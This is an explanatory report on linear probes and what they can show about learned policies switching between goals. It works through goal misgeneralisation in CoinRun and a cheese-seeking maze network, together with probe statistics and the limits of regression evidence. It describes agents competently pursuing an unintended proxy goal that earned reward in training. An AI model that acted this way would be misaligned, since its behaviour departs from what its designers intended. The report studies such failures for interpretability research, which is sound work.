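# What linear probes can establish about changes of strategy in learned policies

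## Policies, strategies and linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to data about a larger learned system to find out what they can predict about that system. In this report, the larger system is a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that chooses the actions of a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot. A policy may pursue one goal in some situations and a different goal in others. To study when and why this happens, researchers often begin with linear probes because they take little computation to fit and are easy to interpret. Deciding what a probe's results establish is harder and requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning and statistics.

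### Policies and rewards

A policy takes in what an agent observes and anything the agent has stored from earlier steps, and returns a probability for each available action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A policy for a mouse on a grid might give 0.5 to "up", 0.5 to "left" and 0 to the other two directions. Language models also fit this definition. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the text so far is the situation, the vocabulary is the set of actions, and the model's output is a probability distribution over that vocabulary.

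Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial. The agent acts for one episode, such as one level of a game, and collects rewards. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count for less. A discount factor γ multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours short routes.

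One of the earliest ways to turn returns into a better policy, the REINFORCE algorithm, changes the policy's parameters θ after each episode like this:

θ ← θ + η · Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here η is a small step size and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which changing θ makes the chosen action more probable, and Gₜ scales the size of the change. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the update makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable. The intended goal is not in the formula, so it can affect θ only through the rewards received.

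### When two goals earn the same reward

A policy can therefore learn the wrong thing while scoring perfectly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues an unintended goal that, like the intended one, earned reward in training. An agent that gets stuck in the new levels has a failure of capability instead.

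*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this point. A training level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go right") is also optimal for the true goal ("get the coin"). Suppose a share α of training levels distinguish the two goals, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on every level loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy.

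In an invented example, the proxy-following policy loses far more return outside training than in it. Only 1% of training levels distinguish the goals, so the policy loses at most 0.01 of return in training. In another environment, 90% of levels distinguish the goals and following the proxy loses more than 0.5 in each of those, so the policy loses more than 0.45.

The theorem establishes that such a policy can pass training, but whether training will produce it depends on the network and the learning algorithm, and the evidence on this is mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on 108 agents with coloured shapes in mazes and found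 that shape tended to matter more than colour. Neither preference could have been inferred from the reward function. More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

### Three meanings of "a change of strategy"

In this report, a strategy is a pattern of behaviour that serves one goal or plan. The term describes what the agent does and implies nothing about its intentions. Researchers use "change of strategy" to describe three different cases.

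In one kind of strategy change, a single fully trained policy behaves differently in different situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to where the cheese was during training in others. The network's parameters stay the same across mazes, so "switching" here means that one fixed function gives different outputs for different inputs.

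A plan can also change in the middle of an episode. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent first plans to push a box onto one target, then settles on another. The network's parameters again stay the same. The change is in its memory, the numbers it carries from one step to the next.

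Finally, behaviour can change during training, as the parameters change. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse on an open grid where the cheese was often, but not always, in the top-left corner. At first the policy moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. After a long plateau it abruptly began heading for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way. After another plateau it went straight to the cheese. Stopping this run early would have produced a mouse that did not seek cheese. Brown and Young also found that preferences learned in a first stage of training survived a second stage that rewarded something else.

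A probe fitted to one snapshot of a network cannot show change over training, so researchers studying such change have to compare snapshots. To study a plan revised mid-episode, they need a label for every step, but one label per situation can be enough to study how a fixed policy chooses between goals.

### How a linear probe works

Imagine an agent that must choose, at some point in each level, between a coin and the exit. A researcher writes y = 1 when it goes for the coin and y = 0 when it goes for the exit, and describes each level by a vector of numbers x. A logistic probe predicts the choice in two steps:

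z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b. The first line adds up the evidence for the coin, and the second converts the total into a probability.

Suppose the two features are the distance to the coin in squares (x₁) and whether an enemy stands in the way (x₂, 1 or 0), and fitting gives w₁ = −0.4, w₂ = −1.2 and b = 2.6. For a coin three squares away behind an enemy, z = 2.6 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.2, and p = 0.55. Without the enemy, z rises to 1.4 and p to 0.80. If the coin is eight squares away with no enemy in the way, z is −0.6 and p is 0.35. Each further square multiplies the odds of going for the coin by e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.67. The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature, so −1.2 and −0.4 do not by themselves show that enemies matter three times as much as distance.

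Fitting means choosing w and b to make a loss small. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p if the agent went for the coin and −log(1 − p) if it did not. In the level where p was 0.55, the loss is 0.60 if the agent went for the coin and 0.80 if it went for the exit. A confident wrong prediction gives a much larger loss. Alain and Bengio (2016) note in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

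Many researchers add an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), to the average loss. A weight then stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the loss faster than λ per unit of weight. With dozens of candidate features, this usually leaves only a few in the probe. When two features carry much the same information, which one remains may be largely accidental.

A probe with enough weights can fit noise, so it should be scored on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit it. Successive steps of an episode resemble each other, and a probe fitted to step 10 may do well on step 11 for that reason alone. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore keeps each episode whole, with 70% of episodes in the training set and 30% in the test set.

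### Features of the situation, or activations of the network

The coin probe above is an input-feature probe. It predicts what the policy did from features that a person chose, and uses no data from inside the network. It would therefore give the same result for any two policies that behave alike, even if they work differently inside.

An activation probe uses the same mathematics but takes its inputs from the policy's activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while processing an observation. The label can be anything the researcher can record, such as a future action, a fact about the environment or an instruction. For labels with more than two values, the probe computes one z per value and uses the softmax function to turn them into probabilities that sum to 1.

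Alain and Bengio introduced these probes as a general tool for neural networks, though others had already fitted similar classifiers to representations of words. They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, because probes take readings at many points in a network without altering it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probe's error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio attribute the drop in error to the layers rearranging information into a form that a linear classifier can read. A probe's success therefore measures how accessible a piece of information is, so a probe can fail even when the information is present.

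*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classes probing as concept-based interpretability, in which the researcher proposes a concept and then looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it. A probe can therefore test only for concepts that somebody has thought to try. The alternative is reverse engineering, in which the researcher takes the network apart and then asks what the parts do.

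### Why accuracy misleads

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a comparison, and the simplest is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. If an agent goes for the coin in half of all levels, the baseline is 50% and the probe has learned a good deal. If it goes for the coin in 85% of them, always guessing "coin" scores within three points of the probe.

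Recovery puts such results on one scale. It is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves, and Allchin computes it as

recovery = (accuracy − majority baseline) / (1 − majority baseline)

so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. The score of 87.8% gives a recovery of 0.76 against the 50% baseline and 0.19 against the 85% one.

Recovery can still be misleading when one label dominates. In the Sokoban study, a probe predicts for each square of the board in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, and for most squares the right label is NEVER. In an invented example with 1,000 squares, 900 are NEVER and 25 belong to each of the four directions, so always guessing NEVER scores 90%. Suppose a probe correctly labels 20 of the 25 squares for each direction, but also gives each direction's label to 20 NEVER squares. It gets 820 + 80 squares right,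 which is also 90%, so its recovery is zero even though it has located most of the pushes and the constant guess has located none.

Bush and colleagues use macro F1 for this reason. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's guesses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The probe has a macro F1 of 0.68, and the constant guess has 0.19. Since a guess that uses no information can still score above zero, macro F1 needs a baseline, as accuracy does.

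### Four claims about a policy

Papers on probes move easily from "we can predict it" to "this is how the policy decides". Between those two statements lie at least four separate claims, each demanding more evidence than the one before:

1. The label is predictable: features of the situation forecast which strategy the policy will follow, better than the majority baseline does.
2. The information is decodable: a probe can read it from the policy's activations better than a stated baseline.
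3. The policy uses the information: changing what the activations encode changes the actions in the way the information implies.
4. The information is the mechanism that selects the strategy: it settles which of the two goals the policy pursues.

In the coin example, a researcher can establish from behaviour alone that distance predicts the agent's choice. Finding the distance in the network's activations is a further but limited result. For Allchin, saying that a probe recovers a state means that the state is "linearly recoverable from the policy's features, and nothing more".

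Showing that a policy uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. In Allchin's version, the experimenter edits the activations along the direction that the probe found, checks whether the policy's preferred action changes as the task's rules predict, and compares the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. The intervention is needed because probe accuracy alone does not establish use. Belinkov describes experiments on language models in which researchers removed information that probes had read with high accuracy, and the models' performance did not necessarily drop by much. A network may also rely on information stored in a form that no linear probe can read.

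The last step, showing that the encoded distance to the coin affects the agent's choice of goal, is the easiest to overlook. An agent might use the distance only to steer once it is heading for the coin, while something else determines whether it heads for the coin or the exit. Editing the encoded distance would then change the agent's movements and satisfy the test for use without affecting its choice of goal. A researcher would have to change the encoded distance alone and see the agent switch from the coin to the exit and from the exit to the coin, across many levels.

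## Predicting a maze agent's choice of goal from features of the maze

Mini and colleagues studied a maze network that goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be, in others. This choice is much like the one between the coin and the exit. They fitted input-feature probes to thousands of runs and found that the layout of a maze moderately predicts which way the network goes. Working out which features of the layout matter was much harder, because nearly all the candidates are distances, and many of them are correlated.

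### The network and its mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, placing the cheese at random within the top-right n × n squares of each maze for network n. Mini and colleagues worked mainly with the n = 5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The network receives a 64 × 64 colour picture of the entire maze and has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, and by the end it reached the cheese in almost every training episode.

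The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and the mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares.

In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere. If it lies on the way to the top-right corner, we can't tell from the mouse reaching it which goal the policy was pursuing. In the useful mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner start out the same and then split. At the square where they split, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square, the mouse has to turn one way for the cheese and another for the corner.

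The researchers drew 10,000 mazes at random, ran the policy once in each, and recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese. They discarded every maze without a decision square. They also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the top-right 5 × 5 region, since those resemble the training mazes and the cheese there is probably only a few steps from the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, which is the majority baseline.

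### Eleven ways to measure closeness

Before running any regression, the team watched videos of the mouse and suspected that it was more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was near the cheese or near the top right, and when the cheese itself was near the top right.

Each suspected factor can be measured in several ways. Distance can mean the straight-line (Euclidean) distance across the grid or the number of steps along the route. "The top right" can mean the maze's single top-right square, here called the corner square, or the whole 5 × 5 region where the cheese lay in training. Combining these options gives ten features, two distances for each of five pairs of landmarks. The eleventh is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the grid. A network could compute this from the cheese's position in the picture alone, without locating this particular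 maze's corner.

Mini and colleagues first fitted a separate logistic probe with an L1 penalty to each feature. Six of the eleven beat the baseline on held-out mazes:

| Feature | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to 5 × 5 region | 77.5% | 0.21 |
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | 77.3% | 0.21 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 0.16 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 0.14 |
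| Steps, cheese to 5 × 5 region | 73.5% | 0.07 |
| Steps, cheese to corner square | 73.2% | 0.06 |

All six had negative weights, so the agent went to the cheese less often when the distances were greater, as the videos had suggested. The other five features scored between 70.8% and 71.3%, slightly below the constant guess. This can happen because fitting minimises cross-entropy on the training mazes rather than errors on new ones. Four of these five features measure how far the decision square is from the top right. That distance alone does not help predict the agent's choice, so one of the three suspicions seems to fail, although it returns in a different form when one probe uses several features.

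### Three features together

With all six predictive features in one probe, accuracy rose to 84.1%, averaged over 2,000 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The researchers then kept only the features whose weights never changed sign over those 2,000 splits. Three passed:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
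- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A probe with just these three reached 82.4%, averaged over ten splits with 20% of the mazes held out each time. Its recovery is

(0.824 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714) = 0.110 / 0.286 ≈ 0.38

One held-out set contains about 1,048 mazes. Always guessing "cheese" gets roughly 300 of them wrong, and the three-feature probe gets about 184 wrong.

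Because the mouse's choice is partly random, a recovery of 0.38 does not mean that the three distances account for 38% of whatever drives it. The mouse's moves are random draws from the policy's probabilities, so two runs in the same maze can end differently. If the policy turns towards the cheese with probability 0.75 at some decision square, no feature of the maze can predict that turn correctly more than 75% of the time. The best achievable accuracy must therefore be below 100%, but by an unknown amount, because each maze was run only once. Running every maze fifty times would give an estimate of that accuracy. Without one, we can't tell whether the three distances capture most of what can be predicted or miss a good deal of it.

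In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues selected features by leaving each one out of the full set and checking whether accuracy on 2,000 test mazes fell. The result was a slightly different probe with four features, which scored 83.3% against a baseline of 69.1%. Because the test mazes helped to choose the features, they were no longer strictly held out. With eleven candidate features and thousands of mazes, the resulting overestimate of accuracy is probably small, but a fresh batch of mazes is a better check than another split of the old one, and the team later ran such a batch.

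### Working one prediction

Mini and colleagues published these weights for the three-feature probe:

z = 1.355 − 1.405 x₁ − 0.577 x₂ − 0.516 x₃

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance between them. The researchers do not state the units, which anyone using the formula would need.

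The distances in the regression cannot be measured in grid squares. Suppose the cheese in an ordinary maze is 10 squares from the corner, and its distance from the decision square is 8 steps along the path and 5 squares in a straight line. Then z is about −19.9, and the predicted probability that the mouse reaches the cheese is about two in a billion, yet the mouse reaches it in most mazes.

The researchers most likely standardised the features, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 is an average maze and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The published numbers allow a rough test, because a logistic probe's average predicted probability should be close to the actual share of positive cases. If the features are standardised, the weights and the correlations among the features give z a mean of 1.355 and a standard deviation of about 1.76.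 Treating z as normally distributed, the average predicted probability is then about 0.71, which agrees with the observed 71.4%. Standardisation is therefore a fairly safe inference, though this agreement doesn't prove it.

On that reading, consider a maze where the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner than usual (x₁ = 1) and somewhat further than usual from the decision square by both measures (x₂ = x₃ = 0.5):

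z = 1.355 − 1.405 − 0.289 − 0.258 = −0.597

p = 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁵⁹⁷) ≈ 0.36

The probe predicts that the mouse will miss the cheese. If the cheese were at an average distance from the corner and nothing else changed, the predicted probability p that the mouse reaches it would be 0.69. If the cheese were one standard deviation closer than average, p would be 0.90. Lengthening the route to the cheese by one standard deviation of steps has a smaller effect, lowering p from 0.69 to 0.56.

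These figures describe the probe, and Mini and colleagues warn against reading them as descriptions of the mouse, as if the distance to the corner mattered to it about two and a half times as much as the number of steps. They disregard the size of the coefficients and rely only on their signs and on how stable those signs are. Even the signs need some defending, because the features overlap.

### When features overlap

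Across the mazes with decision squares, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance between them. Cheese that is farther away in a straight line usually takes more steps to reach. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two distances on the agent's choice of goal.

If two standardised features are almost equal in every maze and the best total effect is −2, a probe could put −2 on one feature and 0 on the other, −1 on each, or −3 on one and +1 on the other. All of these give nearly the same z in every maze and so nearly the same accuracy. Small accidents of the sample determine which one the fitting procedure returns. The L1 penalty helps a little, because it is twice as large for −3 and +1 as for −2 and 0, but it does not rule out opposite signs. Somebody who read the coefficients −3 and +1 literally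 would conclude that one of the distances attracts the mouse.

Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For a given feature, one fits a linear regression that predicts the feature from all the others, and calls the share of its variance that they explain R². Then

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A feature uncorrelated with the others has a VIF of 1. Two features with a correlation of 0.886 have an R² of 0.886² = 0.785, which gives a VIF of 4.65. For the three-feature probe, the researchers calculated VIFs of 4.64 and 4.66 for the two distances from the decision square to the cheese and 1.05 for the distance from the cheese to the corner, so nearly all of the overlap is between the first two. They treated values above 4 as a warning. The square root of the VIF is roughly the factor by which overlap widens the uncertainty of a weight, which is about 2.2 for each of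 the two distances to the cheese.

In the six-feature probe the overlap is far worse. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and from the cheese to the 5 × 5 region are almost duplicates, and each has a VIF of about 108, so the uncertainty of their weights is more than ten times what it would be without overlap. The fitted weights look accordingly odd:

| Feature | Weight alone | Weight among six |
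|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | negative | −2.522 |
| Straight line, cheese to 5 × 5 region | negative | +0.282 |
| Steps, cheese to corner square | negative | +1.142 |
| Steps, cheese to 5 × 5 region | negative | −0.003 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | negative | −1.200 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | negative | −0.523 |

Mini and colleagues print the last figure as +0.523 in their paper, which would be a change of sign, but they count this feature among those that never changed sign. The team's earlier post on the statistics gives −0.523, so the paper is evidently missing a minus sign.

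To deal with overlap between features, the team looked for weights that kept the same sign across many variations of the analysis. The 2,000 random splits that picked out the three features provide one such check, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they all draw on the same mazes. If each training set contains 80% of the data, any two training sets share about 80% of their mazes, so the weights will vary less than they would between fresh samples.

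The researchers also fitted probes to 200 random subsets of the features. Overlapping features distort each other's coefficients mainly when they are in the same probe, so varying the combination of features is a sensible way to expose the problem. In the paper, Mini and colleagues report that the coefficients of all three features kept the same sign throughout. In the earlier post, however, only the coefficients for the two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign. The coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times, and those for the remaining features often did.

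### A sign flip with a possible meaning

The researchers regard the features that changed sign as statistical artefacts and advise against interpreting them. They are probably right about the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5 × 5 region, since it almost duplicates the distance to the corner square. But the weight on the number of steps from the cheese to the corner square went from negative to +1.142, and the shape of the mazes suggests a different explanation for that change.

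Because the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner has to pass through the decision square. The number of steps therefore splits exactly into two parts:

steps(cheese, corner) = steps(cheese, decision square) + steps(decision square, corner)

The six-feature probe includes the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Each weight describes how the probe's prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. With the steps to the cheese fixed, the route from cheese to corner can only get longer if the part between the decision square and the corner does. The positive weight would then mean that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is farther away, which would be unsurprising.

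Two further results fit this reading. In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues found a weight of +1.326 on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region. They had expected a negative weight and could not explain the positive one. In the follow-up analysis, adding the steps from cheese to corner as a fourth feature raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, with a weight of +1.099. When the straight-line distance was added as a fifth feature, it took a weight of +1.239 and the weight on the steps fell to 0.038. The weight moved almost entirely from one feature to the other, as one would expect if both were standing in for the distance from the decision square to the corner.

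This shows a weakness in the selection rule, although it doesn't prove that the mouse responds to that distance. A feature's weight can change sign when other features are added, either because the weights have become arbitrary or because the weight now measures something different. A rule that keeps only features with stable signs discards the feature in both cases. The three surviving features are therefore a cautious selection, and others may well matter.

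### How much each distance adds

Another way to compare overlapping features is to remove them one at a time and see how much accuracy the probe loses. Mini and colleagues report these results:

| Features in the probe | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% | 0.38 |
| Without straight line, cheese to corner square | 75.9% | 0.16 |
| Without steps, decision square to cheese | 81.9% | 0.37 |
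| Without straight line, decision square to cheese | 81.7% | 0.36 |

Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, so it clearly carries information that the two distances from the decision square to the cheese do not. Those two are nearly interchangeable. Accuracy is 77.3% with the corner distance alone and about 82% when either of them is added. Adding the other raises it by at most another 0.7 points, or about seven of the 1,048 held-out mazes.

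Mini and colleagues are already confident that the number of steps influences the policy. In the last two rows, removing the straight-line distance lowers accuracy about as much as removing the steps, so they suspect that both have an influence. But the losses would also be small and similar if the policy responded to only one of the two, or to some third quantity related to both, and the two features were interchangeable measures of it. The confidence about steps comes mainly from experiments on edited mazes, and similar behavior in a regression does not justify the same confidence about the straight-line distance.

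### Does the mouse respond to how near the cheese looks?

The team was particularly interested in straight-line distance. A policy that simply maximised discounted reward would be sensitive to the number of steps to a goal, not to the distance across walls. An effect of straight-line distance would therefore count against the simplest account of the agent, on which it has one utility function and not several drives. One of the researchers, Alex Turner, had proposed testing for such an effect before the project began, which makes the finding more credible than if the team had just noticed it among eleven features.

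Mini and colleagues write in the main text that the straight-line distance predicts behaviour even after controlling for the number of steps, and that this indicates that pursuit of the goal is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness to the cheese. But in the appendix they say they are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

The team's post on the statistics, published in April 2023, about six months before the paper, expresses even more doubt about the straight-line effect, listing it with low confidence and describing the evidence as weak. The main reason is that dropping the straight-line distance from the three-feature probe did not reduce accuracy on the second batch of 10,000 runs. Most of the findings did hold up on that batch, including the ranking of the features and the pattern of sign changes. According to a footnote in the post, Turner would have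 preferred not to make the straight-line effect a headline result of the first write-up. The paper mentions the second batch only to say that the conclusions held on it.

The later, more formal document has stronger wording, but it contains nothing that removes the doubt expressed in the earlier one. The earlier document's low confidence therefore fits the evidence better.

Results from the other networks were similar. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-feature probe to 13 of the 15 networks, including the main one, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out n = 1 and n = 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. In all 13, the weights on the steps to the cheese and on the distance from cheese to corner were negative. The weight on the straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, positive in one, and set to exactly zero by the L1 penalty in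 three.

The main network is also in this comparison, and the sizes of its weights mean little because their order changed between samples. The weight on steps was slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on straight-line distance in the large sample (−0.577 against −0.516), but smaller in the sample of about 550 mazes (−0.348 against −0.745).

Even a reliable straight-line effect could come from the probe's assumption that each extra step lowers z by the same amount, rather than from perception. If the policy's response to steps levels off on long routes, a linear probe will make errors on those routes, and the straight-line distance may help correct them. The distance would then improve the predictions without influencing the mouse. A simple test would be to add a nonlinear term for steps, such as their logarithm, and check whether the straight-line weight remains.

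Given the architecture, straight-line distance to the cheese could plausibly influence the agent's choice of goal. Each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring parts of the image, so a nearby cheese can affect the activations around the mouse after fewer layers than a distant one can, whatever walls are in between. This makes the hypothesis worth testing, but it is not evidence that the trained policy works this way.

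### What "reached the cheese" measures

All of these probes predict whether the mouse reached the cheese by the end of the run, but the question is which way it turns at the decision square. The turn doesn't always match the outcome, and the mismatches affect one feature in particular.

Suppose that a mouse always turns towards the cheese and then, at each step, stays on course with probability 0.98. If a single slip made it miss the cheese, it would succeed 90% of the time on a 5-step route and 55% of the time on a 30-step route. A probe fitted to such runs would have a strong negative weight on the number of steps, even though the mouse made the same choice at every decision square. Real slips do less harm, because a mouse can turn round after a wrong move. But longer routes still allow more random errors, so some of the observed effect of steps may have nothing to do with the choice between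 goals. The researchers mention this possibility in a footnote to their post.

The label "not cheese" covers every run in which the mouse fails to reach the cheese, wherever it ends up. Mini and colleagues found several mazes in which it goes neither to the cheese nor to the top-right region, including one, which they use as a recurring example, where it settles well below that region. They at first set such cases aside as exceptions, but later decided that this was a mistake. Because of these cases, a probe that predicts the mouse will not reach the cheese is not exactly predicting that it will pursue the corner.

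A different label would largely remove both difficulties. A researcher can place the mouse on the decision square and record the probability the policy gives to the first move towards the cheese. This needs only one pass through the network, involves no random draws, and would also remove the unknown ceiling on accuracy. The team considered this label and suspected it would show the straight-line effect more clearly, but judged that collecting the data would take too much extra work, so the published regressions all use the flawed label.

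### Editing the maze

The researchers did use the probability of the first move in their experiments with hand-edited mazes, which is one reason those experiments are stronger evidence than their informality suggests.

In a typical edit, Mini and colleagues redrew the walls to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese, without moving the cheese, the decision square or the corner. This left both straight-line distances in the three-feature probe unchanged, so only the number of steps differed. In the example they illustrate, the policy became far less likely to go for the cheese. They report that edits of this kind reliably reduced the probability of moving towards it.

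Lengthening the route in a given maze is an intervention on the input, and it addresses a problem that regression on randomly generated mazes cannot fully solve. Long routes occur mostly in large mazes, which also differ from small ones in many other ways, such as the number of junctions and the amount of padding around the edge. Any of these differences could be the real influence on the policy, with the number of steps merely correlated with it. The edit keeps the size of the maze and the position of everything in it the same, so if the policy's probabilities change, something about the edit must have changed them.

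It is a little less certain which effect of the edits changed the mouse's behavior. Lengthening the route between two fixed squares requires moving walls and makes the route wind more. The policy might be responding to the extra turns, or to a wall that now stands between the mouse and the cheese, rather than to the number of steps. A suitable control would be to move about as many walls without changing the route's length, much as Allchin compares an edit to a network's activations with an equally large edit in a random direction. The team describes its experience with these edits as extensive but not rigorous, and does not report how many mazes it edited or the average effect.

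The researchers made similar edits to the distance between the cheese and the corner, and they are also confident that this distance influences the mouse's choice. Two mazes in the first write-up by Mini and colleagues show how strong the influence can be. In one, the cheese is near the top right, and the mouse goes four squares out of its way to collect it. In the other, the cheese is far from the top right, and the mouse does not make a two-square detour, even though the cheese is closer to it than in the first maze, both in steps and in a straight line. Because these are two different mazes rather than one maze before and after an edit, the comparison illustrates the effect but does not isolate it.

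The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the hardest of the three features to edit. To change it alone, one has to move the cheese or the decision square, then reroute the corridor so that the number of steps stays the same, while keeping the cheese at the same distance from the corner. The team made few such edits and found the mixed results suggestive but hard to interpret. This distance therefore has the least support from interventions, as well as from the regressions.

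### From the layout to the network

The regressions firmly establish the first of the four claims set out earlier, that features of the situation predict what the policy will do. Three distances predict this clearly better than the majority baseline. For two of them, the number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner, the direction of the effect is the same in all 13 networks. For these two, the edited mazes also show that changing the layout changes what the policy does, which prediction alone cannot show. The evidence on the third, the straight-line distance to the cheese, supports little more than a hypothesis.

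Editing a maze changes the network's input but does not reveal how the network processes it. Lengthening the corridor can show that the policy's behaviour depends on the corridor, but not that the network counts steps or that any of its activations encode their number. A network that had learned only to avoid winding passages might respond to these edits in the same way. The edits also do not show where in the network one goal overrides the other. To find that, researchers have to examine the activations, as Mini and colleagues did when they found channels that track the position of the cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study that builds on their work, attributes an agent's selection of targets to regions of strongly negative activation in the network, which a regression on distances could not have revealed.

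## Whether predictable choices show a change of strategy

The maze regressions show that the mouse is more likely to reach cheese that is nearby. An agent that never changes strategy, and always weighs the value of each goal against its distance, would produce much the same pattern. The regressions therefore do not establish that the network switches between pursuing cheese in some mazes and pursuing the corner in others.

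### Fixed values can produce smooth choices

Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 10 in every maze, and discounts both by γ = 0.95 per step. If the cheese is n steps away and the corner is m steps away, the two options are worth 10 × 0.95ⁿ and 10 × 0.95ᵐ. Suppose also that the agent chooses a little randomly:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = 10 × 0.95ⁿ − 10 × 0.95ᵐ

With the corner 15 steps away, and so worth 4.63, the agent behaves like this:

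| Steps to the cheese | Discounted value of the cheese | P(cheese) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.74 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 4.63 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 2.15 | 0.08 |

The agent's goals are the same in every row, but a logistic probe fitted to its choices would still have a negative weight on the number of steps to the cheese, as the probes fitted to the maze network do.

A deterministic agent can also produce the smooth decline. An agent that always takes the more valuable option goes for the cheese whenever the cheese is closer than the corner. If the corner is equally likely to be any distance from 1 to 40 steps away, this agent takes cheese 10 steps away in 75% of mazes, cheese 20 steps away in 50% and cheese 30 steps away in 25%. A regression on the distance to the cheese alone would show a gradual effect, even though the agent follows a sharp rule.

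An agent that switches strategies can also match the table. It might enter a cheese-seeking mode with probability 0.79 when the cheese is 10 steps away and 0.26 when it is 20 steps away, and otherwise enter a corner-seeking mode. With only one choice per maze, no analysis of the data could distinguish this agent from the one with fixed values.

### The case for several drives

Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who wrote the maze team's post on the statistics, lean towards an account with several drives, which they call shards. In shard theory, a coalition of simple submodules makes a network's decisions. Each submodule favours certain moves, and the situation determines how much influence it has. The maze network would have one shard for cheese and another for the top right.

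The training mazes may explain why distance might affect the influence of the cheese shard. In training, when a move led unambiguously towards the cheese, the cheese was almost always close to both the mouse and the top-right corner. Grietzer and Turner suspect that the network generalised these conditions by degree, so that the cheese shard is more active the more a new maze resembles those in which cheese-seeking moves earned reward. They also suspect that the network responds to more than one kind of closeness, including straight-line closeness.

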